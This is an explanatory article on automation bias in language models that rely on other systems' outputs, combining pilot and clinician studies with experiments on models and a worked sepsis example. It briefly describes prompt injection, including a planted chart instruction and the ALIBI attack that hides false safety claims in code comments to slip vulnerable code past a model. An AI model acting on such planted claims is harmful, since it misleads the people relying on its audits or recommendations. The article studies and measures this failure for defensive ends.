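# Automation bias in language models that use the outputs of other automated systems

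## What is automation bias, and what would it mean in a language model?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to adopt the system's errors. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the other gauges read normal, or a doctor might stop examining a scan because the software marked nothing on it. Psychologists named the tendency in the 1990s in research on cockpits, and others have since studied it in hospitals, control rooms and government offices.

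Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do similar work. They read the output of a search engine, a classifier, a program analyser or another model, and then answer or act. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of models that audit code for security flaws, put such models "in the position of the human user". Experiments can test whether the models also make the human user's mistakes, but those experiments need a definition of automation bias that does not assume a human mind.

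### The human definition

In automation bias, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes this definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The cue can be an alarm, a score or a recommendation, or the silence of an alarm that usually works.

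*Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran with Mosier, defines two kinds of error that follow from automation bias. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong directive or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite other information that contradicts it. An operator who never looks at the gauges and one who reads them but discounts them both make commission errors, but a remedy for one may not help the other.

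Automation bias is closely related to complacency. When a system has nearly always worked, its operator watches it less closely and catches fewer of its failures than he would if he did the job by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, describes the worst case as a clinician using a generally reliable system while handling several tasks near the end of a shift. Complacency is hard to separate from automation bias because inattention is one obvious cause of omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

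People can also trust automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that set much of the field's vocabulary, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", which they attribute largely to false alarms. They use "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to what it leaves the human operator to do. Lee and See (2004) give examples of over-reliance and neglect in *Trust in Automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

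Over-reliance and under-reliance are plainer names for misuse and disuse, and both imply that the person should have acted differently. Deference is a neutral term for adopting an automated output as one's own answer, whether or not that is justified. For example, a pilot who rightly obeys a correct warning is deferring to it.

### How another system's output reaches a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot itself query a database or look up the weather, so developers connect it to programs that can. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two companies' guides for developers, describe nearly the same loop:

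1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of tools and the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model replies with a structured request instead of prose. Asked about the weather in Paris, it names a weather tool and gives Paris as the location.
3. The application, or the provider's own server, runs the operation.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the tool's output added to it.
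5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call and the loop goes round again.

A tool's output reaches the model as more text. OpenAI's guide describes it as typically a string, in a format the developer chooses, which the model interprets as needed. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude receives only the tool's schema (its name and expected inputs) and the result, never the code behind it. A model that reads "25 degrees" has no access to the thermometer. It can compare the figure with the rest of its context (all the text in front of it) or with what it learned in training, or make a second call, but it doesn't have to do any of these. The figure also has no reliability label unless the developer adds one.

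In some systems, the developer pastes another program's output into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to call that program. The result is much the same for the model, because its answer still depends on both the task and the automated output, which appear together in the same text.

Alert triage in software security is an example of such a pipeline. A static analyser is a program that inspects source code without running it and lists possible defects. Many of its warnings are false, which developers cite as a main reason for not using such tools. Some teams now have a language model sort the warnings. A system called LLift uses a model to go through an analyser's candidate bugs in the Linux kernel and discard those that could not arise in practice. Liu and Gao point out that analysers also make the opposite error, and report a safety check that does not exist. A model that accepts such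 a report may judge a vulnerable function to be safe.

Hospitals have begun to combine risk scores with language models. COMPOSER, a system from the University of California San Diego, uses the structured part of a patient's record to compute an hourly risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shashikumar and Nemati describe an extended version in which a language model extracts signs and symptoms from clinicians' written notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that in hospital use, the language model's diagnostic step runs only when the score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, which happens about ten times a day. This saves a good deal of computing, but a sick patient with a score of 0.3 doesn't get the second check, so the first system's output affects the result before the language model reads any notes.

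In other pipelines, the automated output comes from a language model. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return, and one of those tools can be another model. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarise three documents with a sub-agent's help. For each document, the agent received a five-sentence summary but no source text, so a false sentence was hard to catch without prior knowledge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined agents that grade other systems' work and found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change the verdict even when the grading agent can inspect the evidence itself.

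### An invented patient

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman is on a general ward with a urinary infection. Her chart shows a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 118, fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and a nurse has noted that she has been confused since the morning. Together these signs suggest sepsis, but the hospital's classifier has returned a risk score of 0.08, labelled "low risk". A language model has to recommend either an urgent review by a doctor or routine monitoring. It recommends the review when given only the chart, but recommends monitoring when the score is also in its context.

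If the patient does have sepsis, the model has made a commission error, because it acted on a wrong output. The "low risk" label was a false assurance, meaning a wrong automated claim that something is safe. If the classifier had given no warning and the model had therefore raised no concern, the error would be one of omission. A "high risk" label on a healthy patient would be a false alarm. This example uses a reassuring label because, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias among clinicians is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal.

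### A machine version of the definition

With the tool, the model draws its recommendation *y* from the probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), where *x* is the chart and the question and *r* is the tool's output. Without the tool, it draws from *p*(*y* | *x*), and this no-tool answer is the nearest thing a model has to its own judgment. On this definition, a language model shows automation bias when wrong tool outputs regularly lead it to answer incorrectly where it would be right without the tool.

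A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias in people by counting the cases in which a system's wrong output overrode a person's correct first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, adopts this proposal. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure for language models. They plant wrong content in tool returns and define the adoption rate as the share of those cases in which the content appears in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models in their study can name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored search results.

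The override rate is the more informative figure, because people build tools to supply what the model lacks. A model that lacks a fact and takes it from a search engine is doing what its developers intended. Agreement with a tool is therefore weak evidence of automation bias on its own. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) measure deference as the share of cases in which an agent's final label matches the raw output of the classifier it consulted, but they also run the agent without the classifier to see how much deferring harms its performance.

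Models are easier to test than people in one respect. An experimenter has to collect a doctor's first opinion before showing her the score, and having committed to an opinion may change how she treats the advice. With a model, the experimenter can run the same chart twice, once with the score and once without, and no memory carries over between runs. The model's answers do vary from run to run, so Yang and colleagues count an item as known to the model only if at least two of three no-tool answers are correct.

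This definition covers commission errors but not omission errors, which need a separate test in which the tool stays silent. It also leaves out cases where the model would have been wrong without the tool but had the information to check the tool's output. Liu and Gao's models, for example, have the source code, so they could test each of the analyser's claims even where their own verdict would have been poor. Liu and Gao compare a false note with a true note about the same operation. When a model should defer is a separate calculation, because a model can be right about one patient and still do better over many patients by following a classifier that is right more often than it is.

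Mosier's definition of automation bias is partly a theory of causes, since "heuristic" and "vigilant" refer to effort and attention. Those causes may not apply to a model, which doesn't tire during a shift and has the nurse's note in its context whether or not the note affects its answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) cautions, about a different bias, that a model can show a human-looking pattern without reproducing the mechanism that causes it in people. It seems safest to use "bias" to mean a consistent skew in a model's answers, and to rely on separate evidence to determine the cause.

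### Failures that look similar

Sycophancy is agreement with the user. If the doctor types that this looks like a simple infection and the model drops its sepsis warning to match, the pressure came from a person. Sycophancy and automation bias can be hard to separate, partly because Anthropic's format delivers a tool's output inside a user message when a developer's own program runs the tool. Yang and colleagues tested the difference by showing six models the same wrong content, either as a tool return or as information from the user. For web search, the models adopted the content at similar rates, 75.4% and 77.4%. For a code executor, a tool that runs programs and here did arithmetic, the rates were 40.2% from the tool and 1.8% from the user. Sycophancy alone would not produce that gap, but the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange, so the source of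 the content may not fully explain it.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and those who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who had seen 10. A tool return differs from an arbitrary number because it is meant to answer the question. To test for anchoring in the ward example, one could replace the classifier's score with a mention that the woman is in bed 8. If the 8 lowers the model's estimate of her risk as much as a score of 8% does, the effect is anchoring and does not depend on the classifier's authority.

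In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in the data a model reads, and the model obeys it. For example, a line in the chart might tell any AI system to record the patient as low risk. The classifier's score contains no instruction, and a model can defer to it even if nobody has tampered with it. But attackers can exploit that deference too. Liu and Gao describe an attack called ALIBI, which places false safety claims in code comments to get vulnerable code past a model. Some of these claims are presented as reports from analysis tools. Because the comments offer false evidence instead of commands, a filter that looks only for commands could miss them.

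A hallucination is a fluent statement that neither the input nor the facts support. The model might write that the woman's lactate, a blood marker that doctors check in sepsis, is normal when the chart has no lactate result. An error from automation bias has a source, which the model may report faithfully. A checker that tests only whether the context supports each sentence of an answer would therefore catch the invented lactate result but let "low risk" through. The two failures can also occur in sequence, as when a sub-agent hallucinates a finding and the agent above it accepts that finding as a tool return.

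## What have studies of pilots and clinicians found?

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators, where they could deliberately make an automated aid fail and record what the crew did. Medical researchers later adopted much the same method. Participants work with an aid that is usually right but gives a few wrong outputs, and they have access to other information that would reveal the errors.

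### Flight simulators

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The flights included automation failures that could lead to omission or commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire.

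Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot's report that he checked the other instruments is therefore weak evidence that he did.

All of these pilots flew with automation, so their errors alone can't show that automation caused them. A busy crew might miss the same events with ordinary instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared performance with and without automation in a 1999 paper, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the full design. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. The eight trials included 100 such events.

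Half of the students had only the instruments. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments never did.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). For six other events, the aid gave directives that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

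Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. On the other 88 events, where the aid was right, they responded correctly 83.03 times, against 71.85. An aid can therefore prevent more errors than it causes.

The omission result is stronger than the commission result because students with and without the aid faced the same six events. Students without the aid could not obey a wrong directive, so the commission errors have no baseline. The commission errors still replicated in a second experiment with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Participants made an average of 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors, out of a possible six of each.

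### Prescriptions, mammograms and chatbots

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran a medical version of this comparison. They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient, and the students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged only the unsafe medicine for another three, and for the remaining three failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The instructions warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and that students should always check the reference.

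| Software | Scenarios where the student missed the unsafe medicine | Scenarios where the student left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but wrong alerts left them worse off than having no software. False alarms had a larger effect than missing alerts, since students dropped a safe medicine nearly nine times as often when the software flagged it. The effect of missing alerts is harder to interpret because every scenario with a missing alert also had a false alarm. Some students may have removed the flagged medicine and stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem.

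Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice. In a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded images using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded 19.8% correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%.

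The radiologists did not grade the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got right alone. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* found a smaller average effect for clinical aids across several specialties, with faulty advice making a wrong judgment 26% more likely.

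Language models can mislead clinicians in the same way. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises, found that a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, so some of the changes may have come from a second look.

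### How often a wrong output overturns a correct judgment

A wrong final answer doesn't prove that the aid caused it, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Goddard and colleagues' measure reduces this problem by counting only cases where a wrong output led someone to change a correct judgment. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the medical studies in their 2012 review found rates of 6% to 11%, mostly in tasks that did not involve images.

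*Stuck on Suggestions* reports a similar rate for pathology. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a common form of DNA sequencing requires. The experts switched to the AI's side of 25% in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38 (7% of the aided estimates).

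The 560 estimates include some where the AI was right and others where the expert was wrong from the start. A wrong output could not overturn a correct judgment in either case, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher than 7%. The override rate for language models excludes both kinds of case, so comparing it directly with the 7% would make people look more resistant than they are. But the 7% may also overstate the AI's influence, because visual estimates vary from one reading to the next. Without a second unaided reading, nobody can say how many of the 38 switches would have happened anyway.

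A larger trial shows that counting how often clinicians agree with wrong AI outputs can overstate automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI system, four weeks apart. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those 120 (78%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been correct without it.

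Those 12 readings are 0.2% of the total, but they are a substantial share of the readings with a wrong display in which the pathologist was right without the AI. Of the other readings with a wrong display, 26 ended in a correct diagnosis and one in a different wrong diagnosis. The pathologists can therefore have been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings (12 + 26 + 1), and they gave up the correct diagnosis in at least 12 of those 39, or 31%. This figure is rough because all eight pathologists read the same cases, so the 120 readings probably cover only 15 cases.

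The system still did far more good than harm in this trial. After using it, participants changed 477 diagnoses from wrong to correct and 32 from correct to wrong, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support also raised breast cancer detection, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. These gains are compatible with automation bias, because a system that is rarely wrong gives its users few wrong answers to accept.

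### Attention and its limits

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains both omission and commission errors through attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so she gives less attention to whatever seems reliable. If an aid works well, she checks its part of the job less often. Nothing goes wrong as a result, so the next check seems even less necessary. When the aid does fail, she may not be looking at the instrument that would show the failure.

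Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the right instrument. Lyell and colleagues note that some studies link commission errors to people gathering less information, while in others people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The pilots' false memories of confirming cues are consistent with this, since someone who expects signs of a fire may not notice that they are missing.

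Attention may be only part of the explanation. In Skitka's student experiment, participants made more commission errors if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66) or believed that it made them more accurate (0.59). The students answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been explaining behaviour that had some other cause. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But making pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

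**Workload.** If attention is the limiting factor, people should over-rely on automation more when they have more to do. Experiments have found automation bias in people doing a single task, although many researchers have held that it appears only when people do several at once. Lyell and colleagues gave every student some scenarios interrupted by a dose calculation and some with a longer case description, which held 17 pieces of information instead of six. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. This is weak evidence against the attention account, because the longer descriptions may not have made the task much harder. Students didn't miss more errors with them in the scenarios without alerts either. Lyell and colleagues also suggest that automation bias may depend on how hard it is to verify the aid's output.

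**Time pressure.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. Wrong AI output overturned a correct judgment 19 times in 280 in each condition, with and without the countdown. The experts did move closer to the AI's estimates when time was short, with their average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). The overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to establish a difference. Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

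**Experience.** More experienced people tend to defer less, as the mammography results suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience. It was also slightly lower when experts were more confident in their unaided estimates, but higher when they were more confident while using the AI. Some of beginners' extra deference may be sensible, because AI can help them more. In the lung trial, Guo and colleagues found that AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and senior pathologists' by 4.4.

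Using an aid may also erode the skill a person needs to check it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared different periods and was not randomised, so other changes between the periods could explain the drop.

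Users of a more reliable aid see fewer failures to learn from. Someone whose alarm is wrong once in ten cases soon learns that checking it is worthwhile. If it is wrong once in a thousand cases, she may work for weeks without seeing an error and no longer expect the one she has to catch.

A more reliable aid can still be the better choice when its user catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose that one aid fails 100 times in 1,000 cases and its user catches 80 of the failures. A better aid fails only ten times in 1,000 cases, but the user has relaxed and catches two. Her detection rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, but the number of errors she misses has also fallen, from 20 to eight. A measure of automation bias that counts only the cases where the aid fails would rank the second arrangement as worse, even though it is safer overall. The second arrangement becomes dangerous if the aid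 starts to fail more often, for instance because the patients have changed, and the user checks no more than before.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore algorithms that they would do better to follow. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's for tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

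Clinicians can be just as reluctant to accept a system's advice. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by deferring more, although some of the gap may reflect how they questioned the model rather than disbelief in its answers.

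Under-reliance also accounts for most of the remaining errors in Guo and colleagues' lung trial. Pathologists using the AI were still wrong in 8.3% of 5,264 readings, or about 437. The display was wrong in only 94 of those. In the others, more than 300, the system showed the correct diagnosis and the pathologist chose a different one, an error that a hospital checking only for automation bias would miss.

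The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* were likewise reluctant to accept an AI estimate that put an image on the other side of the 25% line from their own, whether or not the AI was right. They were more flexible about the exact percentage. On average they moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's, whereas people typically move about 30% of the way toward someone else's advice. Moving halfway can be reasonable when the adviser is well-intentioned and has made an independent estimate, so a large shift is not in itself a bias. The experts gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but still moved toward them.

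The two lines of research also put people in different situations. Dietvorst's participants saw how the model had performed and then chose whether to use it. A pilot or prescriber gets the aid's output in the middle of other work, often without learning whether earlier outputs were right, and checking it takes effort. People with a poor opinion of the aid may still not make that effort. Skitka's students underestimated the aid, judging its directives correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed roughly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

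## When is deferring to an automated output a mistake?

Deferring can be sensible even when the output turns out to be wrong, because the decision-maker has to choose before finding that out. Few people would criticise a doctor for trusting a wrong result from a laboratory test that is right 999 times in 1,000. Whether deferring is a mistake depends on what the decision-maker could have known about the tool and the case.

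### The rule for a yes-or-no question

Suppose a language model and a tool answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis. The model is right with probability *p* when it answers without the tool, and the tool is right with probability *q*. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. This can happen in two ways:

- The tool is right and the model is wrong, with probability *q*(1 − *p*).
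- The model is right and the tool is wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *q*).

When they disagree, the probability that the tool is right is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

This is more than one half when *q*(1 − *p*) is larger than *p*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *p*. The model should defer if the tool is more likely than the model to be right, and otherwise keep its own answer.

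In the ward example, suppose the classifier is right for 95% of patients and the model, working from the chart alone, is right for 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, they will disagree on 140. The classifier will be right for 95 of these and the model for 45, so the classifier is right in about 68% of disagreements. A model that always defers makes 50 errors instead of the 100 it would make alone. It also gives up 45 correct answers, and it would seem badly biased to anyone who reviewed only those patients.

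But the 90% is an average over all patients, and this woman has a fever, a fast heart rate, falling blood pressure and new confusion. If the model is right 99% of the time on charts as clear as hers (*p* = 0.99), and the classifier is as accurate as before, then the classifier is right in only about 16% of disagreements, and deferring to it is a mistake.

Over-reliance means ignoring evidence about the case at hand. Following the classifier on every chart is better than ignoring it, but is still wrong for this patient. On an unclear chart, where the language model is right only 70% of the time, the classifier would be right in 89% of disagreements, and rejecting its score would be under-reliance.

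Evidence about the case can also change *q*. The first stage of COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego, reads only the structured part of a patient's record. Such a classifier would not receive the nurse's note about confusion, so its usual accuracy may not hold for patients whose clearest symptom appears in a note.

The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right on a particular chart. A model that estimates its accuracy at 99% when it is really 80% will reject good advice even though it applies the rule correctly.

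On questions with many possible answers, the model and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. If their errors are independent, *q* > *p* still identifies the better answer, but even that answer may be unlikely to be right. The model may then do best to search again or admit it doesn't know.

### When the errors are correlated

A model and its tools often fail on the same cases. If a nurse mistypes a temperature, both a classifier and the model that uses its output may go wrong. Two language models may also have learned the same falsehood from similar training text.

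If their errors were independent, the classifier and the model would both be wrong about five patients in 1,000. Suppose they are both wrong about 30 instead. The classifier makes 50 errors in total, so it alone is wrong about 20 patients. The model makes 100, so it alone is wrong about 70. They now disagree about 90 patients, and the classifier is right in 78% of those cases, up from 68% with independent errors. The rule stays the same because subtracting the 30 shared errors from each total still leaves the classifier with fewer errors than the model.

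Correlated errors make agreement between two systems weaker confirmation than it looks, especially when an agent asks a sub-agent that runs on the same underlying model. With independent errors, the two systems agree on 860 patients and are wrong about five of them, or 0.6%. With 30 shared errors, they agree on 910 and are wrong about 3.3% of them.

Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the classifier. If the model is only 70% accurate on unclear charts, a classifier that averages 95% across all charts may be less accurate on the unclear ones too. Comparing the model's accuracy on hard cases with the classifier's accuracy on all cases would then make the classifier look more reliable on the hard cases than it is.

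### When one error costs more than the other

The rule minimises the number of errors, which makes sense only if all errors are equally bad. On a ward they aren't, since an unnecessary review takes some of a doctor's time and a missed case of sepsis can kill. If missing a case is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review, the model should recommend a review whenever the probability of sepsis is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is one half when *k* = 1 and about 5% when *k* = 20.

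Suppose the model estimates a 90% chance of sepsis from the chart alone, and the classifier, which is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike, returns "low risk". The classifier is probably right, but there is still a 32% chance that the patient has sepsis. With *k* = 20, the model should recommend a review anyway, as it should for any *k* above about 2.1.

Now suppose the model is 99% sure the patient is healthy and the classifier returns "high risk". The alarm is probably false, but the model should still act on it because the 16% chance of sepsis is well above the 5% threshold. When misses do more harm than false alarms, a model should therefore require less evidence to act on a tool's warning than to accept an all-clear. The reverse would hold when false alarms do more harm, such as by shutting down a factory.

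### When nobody has told the model how accurate the tool is

Without a reliability label, the model has to estimate *q* from the kind of tool, the developer's description or earlier outputs. For a single output, it can use the tool's average expected accuracy, which is 75% if the tool is equally likely to be 95% or 55% accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time should then keep its own answer, because the tool would be right in only 25% of their disagreements.

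A disagreement is also evidence about the tool's quality. The good tool would disagree with this model in 14% of cases and the poor one in 46%, so a single disagreement raises the probability that the tool is poor from 50% to 77%. An absurd output can be stronger evidence. In one test by Yang and colleagues, doctored search results named "11" as the German chancellor. A model that reads this has good reason to doubt the search tool's other results.

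A tool's published accuracy can be misleading. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a tool that labels every patient "low risk" is right 95% of the time, but its label gives no information about which patients have sepsis. A language model that estimated a 90% chance of sepsis before reading the label should keep that estimate. Interpreting a "low risk" label requires knowing how often the tool gives it to patients with sepsis and how often to patients without it.

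When *q* is uncertain, checking may be better than choosing between the two answers. Liu and Gao built their false analyser notes so that a model could refute each one by reading the code. One note cites line 12 as the place where a function makes sure a number isn't negative, but line 12 contains only a return statement. When a check is this easy, accepting the note without checking is hard to justify, however reliable the analyser usually is.

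### What each measure can show

To see how the common measures behave, suppose that half of the charts are clear and half are murky. The model alone is correct on 99% of the clear charts and 81% of the murky ones, for an average of 90%. The classifier is correct on 95% of each, and its errors are independent of the model's within each half. The table compares four ways of using the classifier. The perfect selector is hypothetical and gives the right answer whenever either the model or the classifier does.

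| Policy | Accuracy | Agreement with the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tool | 90% | 86% | 10% | 0% |
| Always defer | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Defer only on murky charts | 97% | 97% | 50.5% | 45% |
| Perfect selector | 99.5% | 95.5% | 10% | 0% |

For a model that knows nothing beyond these accuracies, the best policy is to defer only on murky charts, but that policy still has an override rate of 45%. Ignoring the tool has an override rate of zero but the lowest accuracy of the four policies.

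Agreement with the tool is the least informative of these measures. A model that never sees the classifier's output will still agree with it on 86% of patients, because both are usually right. Subtracting this baseline shows how much the tool influenced the model, but not whether that influence was harmful.

The adoption rate measures how often a tool's error reaches the user, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a tool is safe to connect. It doesn't measure whether the model could have given a better answer itself. Without tools, the models that Yang and colleagues tested averaged 54.7% on the search questions and 85.3% on the arithmetic, so the same adoption rate would be more worrying for arithmetic if the tools were equally reliable. Yang and colleagues also count only the runs in which the wrong content appeared in a tool's response, so a model gets no credit for avoiding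 the error by never finding it.

The override rate is better evidence of over-reliance, but one weakness is that it covers only cases where the tool is wrong, and the model can't know in advance which those are. A working code executor almost never gets arithmetic wrong, so a model that is right 93% of the time should normally accept the executor's result. Accepting a wrong result is over-reliance only if there was some sign of the error in that particular case. Yang and colleagues altered the executor's output by anything from 1% to a factor of two in their milder condition, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. An error of 1% in a long multiplication is hard to spot, but a negative product of two positive numbers is obviously wrong.

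The other weakness is that a model counts as "knowing" an item if it answers correctly in at least two out of three tries. An item that the model gets right 60% of the time has a 65% chance of passing this test, although the model should defer to a good tool on it. On yes-or-no questions, some apparent overrides would also be ordinary variation between runs, because a model that gets an item right 80% of the time will get it wrong in one run out of five even without a tool. This matters less for open questions, where a model would rarely produce the planted answer by chance. A high override rate is most convincing on items that the model answers correctly every time, or where it could easily have checked the output.

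A matched condition with no tool evidence shows whether adding the evidence changes the answer. Liu and Gao audited the same functions with no notes, with all of the analyser's true notes, and with various selections of true or false notes. Besides making a claim, a note points to a particular operation in the code, and a model may find a bug, or the check that prevents one, because it looked there. Comparing a false note only with no note would therefore mix the effect of the false claim with the effect of directing the model to that operation.

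Liu and Gao therefore rely mainly on comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that both direct the model's attention to the same places. But for a vulnerable function, the true notes can warn of the missing check, while the false ones replace that warning with a guarantee. If the model finds fewer bugs with the false notes, it may have believed the guarantee, or it may just have lost a useful warning. Comparing the false notes with no notes helps to separate these explanations, so an experiment needs both comparisons.

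The gap between a model's accuracy and a perfect selector's shows how much accuracy the model could gain by choosing better between the two answers. It doesn't measure bias, because no real decision-maker knows which answer is right. In the table, even the best available policy falls 2.5 percentage points short of a perfect selector. A fairer benchmark would be the best choice the available evidence allows, but that is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how accurate both systems are on each kind of case.

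None of these measures separates false assurances from false alarms. Changes in accuracy can also mislead, because a model that already marks nearly every function as vulnerable has little room to respond to a false alarm. Liu and Gao instead measure how far false notes move a model's verdicts toward what the notes claim, again relative to true notes about the same operations:

- The assurance shift is the increase in "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions when the notes give false assurances.
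- The alarm shift is the increase in "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions when the notes give false alarms.
- The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift.

Suppose false assurances raise "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions from 20% to 35%, and false alarms raise "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions from 30% to 35%. The shifts are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the asymmetry, the difference between them, is 10 points. If the model had only become more willing to call code safe, whatever the notes claimed, false alarms would not have raised its "vulnerable" verdicts.

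The asymmetry shows which kind of false claim moves a model further. Judging whether the model relies on the tool too much overall requires the two separate shifts, since two shifts of 0.5 give the same asymmetry as two shifts of zero. The size of the asymmetry still depends partly on how much room a model has to move in each direction. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from their first four model configurations, which could have led them to choose one that suited the data. They then fixed the analysis in advance and tested it on seven new models, which is much stronger evidence.

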